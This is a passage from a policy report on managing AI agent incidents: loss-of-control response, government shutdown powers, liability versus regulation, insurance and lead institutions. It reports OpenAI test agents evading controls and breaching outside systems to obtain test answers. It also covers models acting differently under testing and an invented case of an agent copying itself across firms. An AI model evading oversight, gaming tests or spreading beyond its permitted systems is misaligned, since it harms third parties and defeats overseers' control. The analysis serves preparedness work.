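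NIST plans to update its general incident guidance, but its road map has no deadlines, according to MeriTalk. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) explains that one part of the work will cover attacks on AI and the other will cover AI misuse and malfunction. Companies already have security teams for attacks, but many have no equivalent team for an agent that harms people while its own systems are intact.

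### When one company cannot stop it

A company can control its own agent only while it can reach every copy. A year before the 2026 breaches, the US research institute RAND studied situations in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*).

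They found that governments and developers had no shared way to recognise such an event and did not agree on which capabilities or warning signs mattered. Developers did most of the testing themselves, with limited outside checks, and models might behave differently when tested. Companies' safety policies had no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Containment might also fail if the AI gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed.

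Somani and colleagues want governments to agree on a definition and criteria for detection, track computing resources, consider mandatory reporting, and protect employees who raise concerns. They say developers should set escalation procedures, practise them regularly, and prepare rapid, flexible containment. Both groups should coordinate across borders and improve their safety practices.

The events of 2026 support the diagnosis. For example, OpenAI had no obligation to escalate the warning sign it had seen in late May. The report is peer-reviewed but limited as evidence, because it predates the breaches and relies on warning signs that researchers had found in models, such as deception and self-preservation. It also recommends "well-defined" procedures without settling the hardest choice, which is the named person who would have the power to order a shutdown.

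*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) offers a framework for making that choice. It applies only when AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The Hugging Face breach would not qualify, because OpenAI could still isolate the model. If regaining control would be impossible, no response plan can help, so Gruetzemacher recommends strengthening infrastructure beforehand to prevent such incidents. When regaining control would be possible but extremely costly, he distinguishes two kinds of incident.

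In an adversarial incident, an AI deliberately works against human control and adapts to what responders do. Officials should escalate in planned, authorised steps, from closer monitoring to shutting down networks and, in extreme cases, power supplies. In an accidental incident, systems get out of control without any such aim, as when trading agents drain a market faster than people can react. This calls for circuit breakers, automatic stops like those that halt stock trading after a steep fall. In both cases, responders must remove the threat before lifting restrictions. An adversarial system, for example, might have left dormant copies behind.

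The distinction between accidents and adversarial systems is useful, but responders may not be able to apply it quickly. OpenAI's agents cooperated and evaded controls, which looks adversarial, but they were trying to get test answers, not to free themselves from their operators. Treating an adversarial system as an accident could be dangerous, because circuit breakers are meant to be reset quickly. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the categories can overlap. His framework is conceptual, with no trial or data to support it, and it leaves out detection, verification and geopolitics. He maintains that a response should still work when detection is poor.

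That is hard to accept for the most drastic measures, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose shutting down a region's data centres would cost $2 billion and would prevent $15 billion of harm if an alarm were real. The shutdown is worth ordering only if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 13%. An official who put the chance at 10% should wait, and better verification might show whether the alarm is real.

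The same figures support Gruetzemacher's other main recommendation, making society better able to withstand containment. If backup systems halved the cost of the shutdown to $1 billion, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the official should act at once. Backup power and food reserves would also help in storms and wars. His claim that they might deter a hostile AI from attempting a takeover is much more speculative.

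### Whether a government can order a shutdown

The US government has come close to doing so once. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter telling it to suspend access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including those it employed. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, but the company understood that officials believed they had learned of a way around a model's safeguards.

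The letter did not order a general shutdown, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. Anthropic could not guarantee that it would block only foreigners, so it disabled both models for everyone. Requests to them were returning errors by 9:59 p.m., according to the newsletter AI Central's *Grounded*, so the shutdown took at most four hours and 38 minutes.

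Just Security concludes that the order probably rests on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department privately inform a company by letter that it needs a licence. Officials have often used such letters for computer chips bound for China, but had never used them to restrict who may use an AI model, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026). An essay in Harvard Law Review questions whether the rules extend that far, because the letter targeted the models themselves and the department has said that potential access alone is not a "release" of technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the authority plausible but the facts unclear.

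The evidence behind the order is also unclear. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, whose bureau administers export controls, said it was based on "our evaluation of the risks". When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said assessment was the job of a centre at NIST, S&P Global reported. A company told to shut down within hours can't easily challenge an assessment it hasn't seen. Secrecy may be justified when the details would help attackers, but an independent reviewer should be able to check them soon afterwards.

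Export law is a poor tool for stopping a runaway agent. It controls who may use a model, so it may not cover an agent that American staff run on American servers. Governments have several broader powers that could apply to AI, though legislators designed most of them for other emergencies.

| Law | Who can use it | What it could reach | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Communications Act of 1934 | The president | Facilities for wire communication | Requires war or a threat of war; nobody has tested it on data centres |
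| US search warrants | A judge, at investigators' request | Malicious software on computers in the US | Requires evidence of a crime |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | A general-purpose model on the EU market | May not reach a model that a company uses only internally |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | Ministers | Almost any facility in the country | Requires a serious emergency; regulations soon lapse unless Parliament approves them |
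| Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 | A minister | Operators of critical infrastructure, including some data centres | Requires serious national harm and no adequate alternative |

The search warrant is the most practical US power for dealing with copies of an agent on other people's machines. In April 2021 the FBI used one to remove malicious code from hundreds of computers running Microsoft's email software without asking the owners first. But a warrant depends on a suspected crime, and the main US hacking offences require intentional access. Investigators could get a warrant while they still reasonably suspected a human attacker, but might lose that basis once a developer admitted that its agent had acted alone.

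The EU power is the only one in the table that lawmakers wrote for AI. The Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine one that refuses. But withdrawing a model from sale does not remove copies already running elsewhere, and an agent can act faster than the Commission can impose a fine. The British and Australian laws are a more direct way to order a data centre disconnected within hours, provided the harm is serious enough. Britain did not use its emergency powers even during the Covid-19 pandemic.

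### Harm that crosses a border

These powers mostly apply only within a country's own borders. When OpenAI's agents entered the Medicare portal in June, Australian officials could have closed the portal or blocked the traffic had they known about the intrusion. But they would have had to ask OpenAI or the US government to switch off the agents, which were running on OpenAI's systems.

The breach went unnoticed for roughly the first 54 days of the 84-day delay, and OpenAI then stayed silent for a month. Better monitoring would shorten the first period, but the silence was a failure of response. With a list of named contacts at foreign governments, OpenAI would not have needed to email a public inbox. Under the American practices, companies should notify affected parties, which would include Services Australia, but the advice on notifying government concerns US agencies.

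Delay is more dangerous when the governments involved distrust each other. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). If an American agent broke into a Chinese hospital, American officials could use the channel to explain promptly that nobody had ordered an attack. Hugging Face first assumed that a person had directed the agents, and a government could make the same mistake about a rival state.

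A government can't send such a warning until it knows what happened. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to the July breach, and Washington could not have told Beijing anything useful before then. The warning also has to be believable, which is difficult because a state that had ordered an attack would have every reason to call it an accident. Sharing the agent's logs would help, but they might reveal how an advanced model works. A channel for exchanging warnings would not by itself give either government power over machines in the other country.

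### Thirty hours, three companies

These problems occur together in the following invented case. Ledgerline, a software company in Chicago, uses a commercial model from a US developer to run an agent that chases unpaid invoices. One of Ledgerline's customers, Wattle Payroll in Melbourne, shares a login with Pallet Row, a freight company in Brisbane. On Friday evening in Chicago, which is Saturday morning in Australia, the agent begins altering payment records and copying itself.

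| Hour | What happens | Who could stop it, and what prevents them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent enters Wattle's systems with a stored login and starts a copy on Wattle's cloud account | Ledgerline, but its monitors have not noticed |
| 2 | The copy enters Pallet Row and installs another on its server, which runs on an open-weight model | Only Pallet Row can stop the newest copy, and its office is closed |
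| 5 | An alert reaches Ledgerline's engineer, who stops the original agent and saves its logs | Ledgerline has no control over the copies |
| 6 | Ledgerline emails Wattle and asks the developer to cut off Wattle's access to the model | Nobody at Wattle reads the inbox at weekends, and the developer will not cut off a paying customer on another firm's word |
| 26 | Ledgerline reaches Wattle's head of security, who shuts down the copy in the cloud | Wattle cannot enter Pallet Row's server room |
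| 30 | Pallet Row's manager, reluctant to delay deliveries, finally disconnects the server | Nobody else had the power to do it |

The developer could have stopped the copy at Wattle in minutes, but that would have interrupted thousands of people's wages. The request to cut Wattle off might also have come from a criminal trying to sabotage a rival. The developer could not have stopped the copy at Pallet Row because it ran on a different model, and export controls would not have helped either. An Australian minister could have ordered Pallet Row to disconnect only if the incident threatened serious national harm, which altered freight invoices probably would not. The minister would have had a much stronger case if the third company had run a power grid.

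If each contract had named a contact available at any hour, and Ledgerline's had set out how the developer would verify an urgent request, Ledgerline could have reached Wattle at hour 6 and Wattle could have reached Pallet Row at hour 7. These terms would have been cheap to add. If the copy at Pallet Row caused $5,000 of damage an hour, stopping it 23 hours earlier would have prevented $115,000 of it.

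The evidence is still at risk after hour 30. Pallet Row's manager wants to wipe the server and reopen on Monday, but that would destroy the best evidence of what the agent did and weaken any claim against Ledgerline. Copying the disk first might take a few hours. No official is likely to be in charge of this decision, so the manager may be getting advice from someone at Ledgerline or Wattle, whose interests differ from Pallet Row's.

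### What exercises have tested

Emergency services rehearse for rare events that involve several organisations. In June 2024, CISA held an exercise on AI incidents at a Microsoft site in Virginia, with more than 50 AI experts from government and industry. According to SecurityWeek, participants looked for ways to share information, assessed their response procedures and identified improvements. The exercise covered events that jeopardise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system or connected systems. It therefore resembled an attack on an AI system more than a case in which an agent harms strangers while its own systems remain intact.

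In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute role-play in which participants make decisions about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. An hour-long exercise can reveal that two managers each thought the other could order a shutdown, but it can't test whether a company in another country would answer a call at a weekend.

The agencies' practices, RAND's recommendations and NIST's road map all call for more exercises. SANS suggests practising with two or more serious incidents in the same week. This is a realistic test for developers, because a flaw in one model could bring calls from hundreds of customers at once. A useful exercise on the Ledgerline case would include the developer, a cloud company and officials from both countries, and would measure how long each took to find the person with authority to approve action. It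 should also include a false request to cut off a customer, since saboteurs could easily exploit a developer that obeys every urgent call.

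## How prevention and preparedness affect each other

Contact lists, drills and insurance premiums cost money that a company could have spent on stopping its agent from misbehaving. Whether that matters depends on how prevention and preparedness affect each other. One view is that each makes the other work better. Another is that firms take less care when they expect somebody else to pay. A third is that preparation helps with ordinary losses but is useless against harm that nobody can repair.

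### Lawsuits afterwards and rules beforehand

Liability belongs to preparedness and safety regulation belongs to prevention. In the best-known comparison of the two, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell identifies four factors that determine which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm could pay for it, whether that party might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

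The argument for using both liability and regulation starts from the premise that a company usually knows its own risks better than a regulator does. The threat of damages lets each company choose precautions that match its own risks, while a regulator who can't see how companies differ has to set one standard for all of them. But the threat is weaker if the company couldn't pay or its victims might not sue, whereas a rule applies to poor companies as well as rich ones. If each approach is strong where the other is weak, using both should usually be better than relying on either.

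Shavell turned this into mathematics in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). A firm spends x on care, which gives it a probability p(x) of causing an accident that does harm h. Society does best if each firm minimises

x + p(x) × h

A firm that faces only lawsuits instead minimises

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where q is the chance that victims sue and y is the firm's wealth. It takes too little care if q is below one or if the harm would exceed its wealth. A regulator who knows only the average harm sets the standard that would suit the average firm.

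Suppose three firms run AI agents. An accident would cost outsiders $4 million at either of the first two firms and $100 million at the third. A firm that spends nothing on care has a 1 in 10 chance of an accident. Spending $100,000 reduces the chance to 1 in 20, $400,000 to 1 in 50, $500,000 to 1 in 60 and $900,000 to 1 in 100. All three firms could pay for the harm in full, but victims sue after only one accident in four.

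| Arrangement | Each safer firm spends | The dangerous firm spends | Total cost of care and expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | $100,000 | $900,000 | $2.5 million |
| Lawsuits alone | Nothing | $400,000 | $3.2 million |
| One standard alone | $500,000 | $500,000 | $3.3 million |
| Lawsuits and a standard | $100,000 | $400,000 | $3.0 million |

When officials combine the standard with lawsuits, they can lower the standard from $500,000 to $100,000, because the threat of lawsuits keeps the dangerous firm spending $400,000. This spares the safer firms spending that did little good. But if the chance of a lawsuit fell below 10%, the dangerous firm would no longer find it worth spending $400,000. Officials would then do best to restore the $500,000 standard, and lawsuits would add nothing because no firm would spend more than the standard required.

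Agent harms differ a lot on Shavell's four questions, so the case for combining the two is stronger for some than for others.

| Question | A customer's deleted database | A break-in at a stranger's company | A society-wide disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows the risk? | The firms involved, which favours liability | Developers know their own tests, but officials may see a wider pattern | Nobody knows it well |
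| Could the injurer pay? | Usually, unless a contract caps the damages | A large developer could, a small operator might not | No, which favours regulation |
| Could it escape a lawsuit? | Yes, if the claim is too small to be worth the cost | Yes, if the victim can't trace the agent | Yes, if the courts stop working |
| What would each system cost? | Liability is cheaper, because courts examine only the cases that go wrong | Tracing and experts make lawsuits expensive | The cost of regulation is small beside the harm |

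Shavell argues in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (2012) that negligence costs less to enforce than regulation, because an inspector has to check firms that will never hurt anyone, while a court examines a firm's precautions only after an accident. This advantage is large for AI agents that do routine business tasks, because there are so many of them.

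Reporting, which is part of preparedness, could also improve prevention. In an extension of the 1983 model, each firm knows its own circumstances, but only the regulator knows a factor that affects every firm's risk. For AI agents, that factor might be how readily the newest models try to escape from tests. Each developer sees its own near misses, but an official who received reports from all of them could notice that escapes were becoming more common and raise the standard.

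The model assumes that every firm obeys the standard. Its results therefore have little bearing on people who run open-weight agents anonymously, because rules and lawsuits don't much affect people who can't be found.

The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer give a reason not to apply both safety regulation and liability in full. Some innovations benefit society more than the firm that makes them, and fear of lawsuits can stop the firm from going ahead. The economists propose that officials assess the risk in advance and set safety standards. Firms that met the standards would face smaller penalties or, in some situations, no liability.

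In the three-firm example, if a firm that met the $100,000 standard could never be liable, the dangerous firm would cut its spending to $100,000 and the total cost would rise from $3.0 million to $5.7 million. Officials who wanted to end lawsuits would first have to restore the $500,000 standard. The example leaves out the benefits of innovation, which are the reason for the proposal, but it shows that a standard designed to work alongside lawsuits can't safely replace them. No agency has measured how much the ten federal practices for AI incidents reduce harm, so a modest reduction in penalties for firms that follow them would be easier to justify than immunity.

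### Whether cover makes firms careless

In the moral hazard argument, insurance or a compensation fund shifts part of a loss away from the firm that could have prevented it, so the firm has less to gain from precautions. If the insurer or fund can't observe those precautions well enough to charge more when they are missing, the firm will skip some of them and accidents will become more common.

Nobody has measured how prevention and preparedness affect each other for AI agents. The most direct evidence comes from American car insurance laws. Starting in the 1970s, most states began to require drivers to carry liability insurance. Some also adopted no-fault laws, which make each driver's own insurer pay for injuries regardless of who caused the crash and restrict lawsuits between drivers.

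Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, compared road deaths in all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998, as states changed their laws at different times. Because dangerous roads may lead people to buy insurance, a simple comparison of insured and uninsured drivers would be misleading. The study therefore used changes in insurance caused by the new laws rather than by drivers' own choices, a method called instrumental variables. Compulsory insurance reduced the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from about 12.9%. Each one-point fall in that share led to about 2% more deaths.

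Cohen and Dehejia compared no-fault laws with compulsory insurance alone to isolate the laws' effect. They estimated that the laws' limits on lawsuits increased deaths by about 6%, or 2,400 to 3,200 a year nationwide.

These figures are uncertain. If compulsory insurance cut the uninsured share by 2.4 points and each point raised deaths by 2%, the laws should have raised deaths by about 5%. But when Cohen and Dehejia measured the effect of the laws on deaths directly, they found no consistent result. They suggest that people who stayed uninsured drove more carefully once driving uninsured was illegal, which offset some of the extra deaths. That is plausible, but it weakens their method, which assumes that the laws affected deaths only through the number of insured drivers. They argue that this flaw would lead them to underestimate the harm from insurance. Both main estimates also lost statistical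 significance when they looked only at the years close to each change in the law, though this left them with far less data.

Other studies have had mixed results. Research described in Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, put death rates 5.5% to 9.9% higher under no-fault laws. *On the Road Again*, which covers American states from 1982 to 2006, links higher minimum levels of compulsory cover to more deaths. But Loughran's *The Effect of No-Fault Automobile Insurance on Driver Behavior and Automobile Accidents* (2001) found no evidence that no-fault laws raised fatal accident rates in the 16 states that adopted them between 1971 and 1976. Earlier studies that Cohen and Dehejia reviewed found more deaths, fewer deaths or no significant change, but did not separate the effect of no-fault laws from that of the insurance requirements that usually came with them. An increase of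 a few percent is therefore a reasonable estimate, but the true effect could be zero.

The effect could be larger or smaller for AI companies than for drivers. Insurance might weaken a company's caution more, because a careless driver risks their own life while a developer's staff are usually safe from their agent's mistakes. But a company has a reputation to protect, and its insurer can ask for an agent's logs and permissions before setting a price, whereas car insurers in the period studied could seldom watch their customers drive.

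Insurers can encourage precautions more by lowering premiums for them than by making customers bear a small part of the loss. Suppose a firm faces a 2% chance of a $5 million loss, and a $40,000 safeguard would halve that chance. An uninsured firm that could pay the loss would buy the safeguard, because it saves $50,000 on average. If an insurer covered 90% of the loss for a fixed premium, the safeguard would save the firm only $5,000. The firm would have to bear more than 80% of the loss for the safeguard to be worth buying. But if the insurer verified the safeguard and reduced the premium by the $45,000 it expected to save, the firm would buy it. Knowledge at Wharton reports that charging bad drivers more is a similar remedy for no-fault laws.

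Even if the 6% increase applied to agents, victims could still be better off with insurance. Suppose agents cause 100 breaches a year, each costing $100,000, and victims recover 30% of their losses, leaving them to bear $7 million. If compulsory insurance led to 106 breaches but raised recovery to 80%, victims would bear about $2.1 million, although total harm would rise by $600,000. Cohen and Dehejia point out that, in general, the effect on victims depends on whether better compensation outweighs the extra accidents. The balance is much less favourable for deaths.

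The road studies are evidence only about insurance and limits on liability. A list of emergency contacts pays a company nothing when its agent causes harm, so it doesn't create the same temptation to take less care. A company might still run riskier tests because it trusted its shutdown procedure, but none of these studies measured that kind of effect. Companies can also be careless without insurance. The largest developers can't buy enough cover for their biggest risks, and OpenAI still left its hacking tests out of its monitoring.

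### Harm that nobody can repair

Courts award damages to return victims, as far as money can, to the position they were in before the harm. Money can't do that for someone who has died or for a patient whose medical history strangers have read, and after a society-wide disaster there might be nobody left to pay or to claim. The threat of damages would also do little to deter a company that the disaster would bankrupt anyway. These limits are an argument for putting prevention first.

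The argument is sound for compensation, but preparedness also includes response, which can limit a harm while it is still growing. Suppose the agent in the Ledgerline example had copied 1,000 patients' files an hour from Wattle's systems. Reaching Wattle after six hours instead of 26 would have reduced the number of patients exposed from 26,000 to 6,000. The other 20,000 would have kept their privacy, which no payment could restore once lost.

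Some financial penalties also apply before the harm. A speeding driver pays a fine even if nobody gets hurt. Lawmakers could likewise fine a developer for running a dangerous test without monitoring, whether or not an agent escaped. Trout's proposed fee for each training run and Weil's proposed extra damages after small incidents would make a developer pay while the disaster can still be avoided. Unlike compensation, these charges don't depend on anybody surviving to sue, although officials or juries would still have to estimate the danger.

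Prevention and response can multiply each other's effect. If an agent has a 1% chance of escaping and responders would stop four escapes out of five before serious harm, the chance of serious harm is 0.2%. Prevention alone would have to make escapes five times rarer to achieve that. This assumes that prevention and response fail independently. If the agent can disable the monitoring that both rely on, responders won't know about the escapes that matter most, and the chance of serious harm could stay close to 1%.

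Response helps least when a harm happens too fast for a person or an automatic control to interrupt. Nobody could have interrupted the nine-second deletion at PocketOS, for example. The case for putting prevention first is therefore strongest when a harm is both this fast and permanent. The case is weaker for slow harms, even permanent ones, and for ordinary financial losses, where money repairs most of the damage.

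### From one firm's accident to everyone's standard

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) argues in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) that awareness of new risks, quick policymaking and incident response should ideally reinforce one another, partly because officials can learn from an incident which rules need revising. The events of 2026 partly test that idea.

Investigating one incident can help prevent others. OpenAI published its findings on the Hugging Face breach in August, and in October the federal agencies advised developers to monitor their agents and check the monitors. The breach does not fully explain this advice, since NIST was already working on AI incidents in May. But developers now have a public example of what can go wrong and official advice on how to avoid it.

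A victim can then use that advice in court as evidence of what a reasonable developer would have done, though it doesn't bind the judge. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs had lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Judge Learned Hand held the owners responsible even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time, because a whole industry can lag behind reasonable care. By the same reasoning, a developer couldn't defend leaving its tests unmonitored by showing that its rivals did the same.

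Insurers can then add the same precautions to their application forms, as lawyers expect them to do with the official definitions. This gives the advice some force over companies that nobody has sued. Finally, a legislature or regulator can make the precautions compulsory. In many American states, breaking a safety law can establish negligence by itself, though obeying the law is usually not a complete defence. A rule based on one firm's accident would then make it easier for later victims to win their lawsuits.

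The American anaesthetists who earned cheaper malpractice cover went through much of this process. Prevention can help preparedness in return. Insurers can use failure rates from safety tests to set prices, and courts can use risk assessments as a record of what a company knew. Limiting an agent's permissions also helps responders, who can cancel two credentials in minutes but may not have a complete list if the agent holds 40.

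### Where the lessons get lost

Fear of lawsuits can stop this process at the start. Suppose a developer discovers why its agent escaped. Publishing the explanation would save ten other developers $100,000 each in expected losses, but would add $300,000 to the damages the first developer expects to pay. The developers as a group would gain $700,000, but the first has a reason to keep its findings private, and legal privilege can help it do so.

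Under Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a victim generally can't use a repair made after an accident to prove that the company was negligent. Without this rule, a company might hesitate to fix a known danger. But many courts don't extend the protection to the investigation that led to the repair. Hugging Face might therefore be unable to use OpenAI's new monitoring as proof of negligence, but still be able to use OpenAI's published finding that such monitoring would have caught the breach. A cautious company could make the repair and publish nothing, which would protect its own potential victims but not warn other companies. Safe harbours for early reports are one attempt to change this incentive.

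Courts may also never get the chance to set a standard. Hugging Face has not sued, so no court has yet ruled on what care it owed or was owed in the best-documented breach of 2026. Many other disputes end in private settlements. A case that does reach judgment may take years, and a 2029 ruling on what was reasonable in 2026 might concern tests and models that nobody uses any more.

Insurers can weaken the incentive for prevention by excluding AI losses instead of asking about precautions, because customers without cover can't lower their premiums by installing safeguards. Officials can also draw too narrow a lesson from an incident. Better isolation of hacking tests would make another Hugging Face breach less likely, but it wouldn't have protected PocketOS, whose agent was doing ordinary work with a valid credential.

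CNAS recommends a government mechanism for reviewing incidents and learning from them. This would reduce dependence on what each company chooses to reveal, provided that the reviewers could obtain logs and publish their conclusions. Companies that fear lawsuits might still resist handing over facts that a victim could use.

### Whether to spend on response while prevention is short of money

Critics of spending on response argue that AI safety budgets are limited, that prevention is already underfunded, and that stopping a harm is better than cleaning up after it. They conclude that taking money from prevention would increase the harm. Supporters reply that some agents will escape no matter how much developers spend on prevention, and that the skills and procedures for dealing with them take time to build.

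Much of this dispute depends on diminishing returns. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that an agent escapes, at a cost of $500 million. The first $5 million spent on prevention would cut that chance to 5%, and another $5 million would cut it to 4%. The first $5 million spent on response would cut the cost of an escape to $300 million, and another $5 million would cut it to $270 million.

With only $5 million, prevention is the better choice, because it leaves an expected loss of $25 million a year, compared with $30 million for response. With $10 million, it is best to spend half on each, which lowers the expected loss to $15 million, compared with $20 million if all the money goes to prevention. But if the harm would be too fast or too permanent for responders to reduce, all $10 million should go to prevention. The critics are therefore right about the first $5 million in this example,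 and about the full $10 million when responders can't reduce the harm. Real decisions are harder because nobody knows these percentages.

Critics also fear that governments will use preparedness as a reason to avoid rules. The White House already prefers lawsuits to new regulation, and CNAS presents better readiness partly as a way to manage risk without "onerous regulations". Politicians might feel less need to prevent a disaster once they had a plan for it, which would be a kind of moral hazard. But CNAS also wants officials to plan for compulsory testing and information sharing in case voluntary arrangements fall short, so supporting readiness doesn't require opposing rules.

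CNAS also argues that a practised response would keep a single accident from causing a panic that set AI back for years, as it says Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did to nuclear energy. This will persuade people who think AI development should continue at its present speed, but those who think developers are moving too fast may consider such a setback useful because it would give regulators time to catch up.

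Some response measures need too few resources to compete seriously with prevention. Adding a weekend phone number to Ledgerline's contracts, for example, would have taken a lawyer about an hour. A national team able to trace escaped agents and judge when to disconnect a data centre would compete more with prevention, because it would need many of the same specialists who test models before release.

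## Which institutions should lead

A national response team would need an institution to hire its members, decide when it may disconnect a data centre, and answer for its mistakes. Testing models, investigating breaches and paying victims also need an institution in charge, which can be a different one for each task.

### Four tests for a lead institution

A lead institution needs to find out what an agent did and why, quickly enough to limit the harm. It needs legal power to make companies hand over records and change or stop a practice. It also needs independence from industry, so that it doesn't lose funding, staff or access when its conclusions cost an AI company money. Shavell's comparison of lawsuits with regulation already covered knowledge and enforcement, but speed and independence matter more when choosing who should act.

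| Institution | Information | Speed | Legal power | Independence | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | The most | Minutes | Only over their own systems and customers | None | Both, for their own agents, but not to judge their own work |
| Courts | Can compel evidence once somebody sues | Usually years | Strong over the parties | High | Preparedness |
| Legislatures | Mostly second-hand | Months or years | The strongest | Mixed, since companies lobby them | Neither, except to choose and empower a leader |
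| Insurers | Claims and application forms | Days or weeks | Only through the policy | Fair | Preparedness |
| AI safety institutes | Test results, where developers give access | Days or weeks | Usually none | Limited by their need for access | Prevention |
| Cyber agencies | Reports from many victims | Hours | Mostly advice to private companies | High | Preparedness |
| Disaster agencies | Little about AI | Hours | Emergency money and staff | High | Preparedness for large physical harms |
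| Financial and consumer regulators | Records of the firms they supervise | Months | Strong within their field | Usually high | Both, within their field |
| Auditors | Inside access, by contract | Weeks or months | None | Weak, since the company pays | Prevention, if somebody else can enforce their findings |

Only OpenAI could connect its agents to the Hugging Face breach and isolate the model responsible. Nobody else can lead on stopping a developer's own agents. But a developer that also judges its own safeguards has an obvious incentive to find them adequate.

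Auditors could correct that bias, but they have their own. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting in 2000, the year before the company collapsed. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a public board to inspect auditors. No equivalent board inspects auditors of AI companies.

AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, face a partly technical problem in testing agents. Sayash Kapoor of the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that older tests of a flight-booking agent check only whether it booked the right flight. An agent could pass despite making a serious mistake along the way, so testers need to examine every step, which takes more staff and more access than checking the result.

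Legislatures can give other institutions powers they lack, but they are badly placed to run anything themselves. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. A new cross-party House caucus plans to act as a rapid-response body when AI systems malfunction, using its members' contacts to find out what happened. A caucus can't issue subpoenas, so it would depend on what companies chose to tell it.

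Cyber agencies are best placed to lead when an AI agent breaks into computers, because they already take reports from victims and work with their counterparts abroad. They would be little help with a false tip to the police or an unwanted $31,000 sponsorship. Disaster agencies know even less about AI agents, but they would know how to respond if one cut off a city's water. None of the incidents disclosed in 2026 would have needed a disaster agency.

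Sector regulators have more power over AI than their names suggest. American bank regulators, for example, can examine companies that perform services for banks, which could include the provider of a bank's AI agent. But each sector regulator sees only its own field, so a flaw that appeared in banks, hospitals and car-rental firms in the same week might look like three small problems.

### The American arrangement

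The Super Intelligence Force has the widest remit of any US body on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. According to Stan, the Force adopted its charter on 15 October 2026 and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. It has commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on subjects that include "model control and accountability", but it discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting. Although its members can direct their own agencies, the Force itself can't fine a company or impose a duty that isn't already in a statute.

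Two bodies connected to it do have legal power. The Justice Department can prosecute, and its own AI task force coordinates those cases. According to the law firm Bracewell, federal prosecutors should notify that task force, when it asks, before opening an investigation or bringing charges involving AI. This could prevent two offices from pursuing the same breach, but it also makes it easier for political appointees to stop a case. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can compel companies to produce documents, and its inquiry covers OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown University law professor, told senators that the FTC's ban on unfair and deceptive practices could make AI companies accountable, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). But the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first breach of that ban, and a 2021 Supreme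 Court ruling made it harder for the agency to recover money for victims. The FTC is therefore more useful for changing a company's conduct than for compensating a business like PocketOS.

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models for the government. Its scientists examine unreleased models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other companies, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. If each specialist costs $250,000 a year, including equipment, CAISSI can afford 40 people and the British institute about 320.

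CAISI also has no permanent director. The White House had Collin Burns removed within days of his appointment in April after learning that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Fall, his successor, left after three months, and Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, is filling in. The Burns case shows that the independence test is awkward to apply, because many of the people who understand advanced models learned about them at the companies the centre has to examine.

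In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to its science and cyber directors. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November, staff were informally reporting to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. The centre had already stopped publishing its evaluations. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money and influence. Both could happen, but outsiders could check whether the critics were right only if the centre published its results.

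Access to models is also voluntary. Under Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, developers may give the government a model up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The NSA uses classified tests to decide which models qualify, according to SOFX's *Trump Signs AI Order Putting NSA at Center of Pre-Release Model Testing* (2026). CAISSI tests the selected models, a defence official is designing the reporting system, and the intelligence director chairs the Force. A bill by Senator Hawley, co-sponsored by Senator Richard Blumenthal, would put another testing programme in the Energy Department.

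### The White House accord and the states

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The signatories promised four layers of control:
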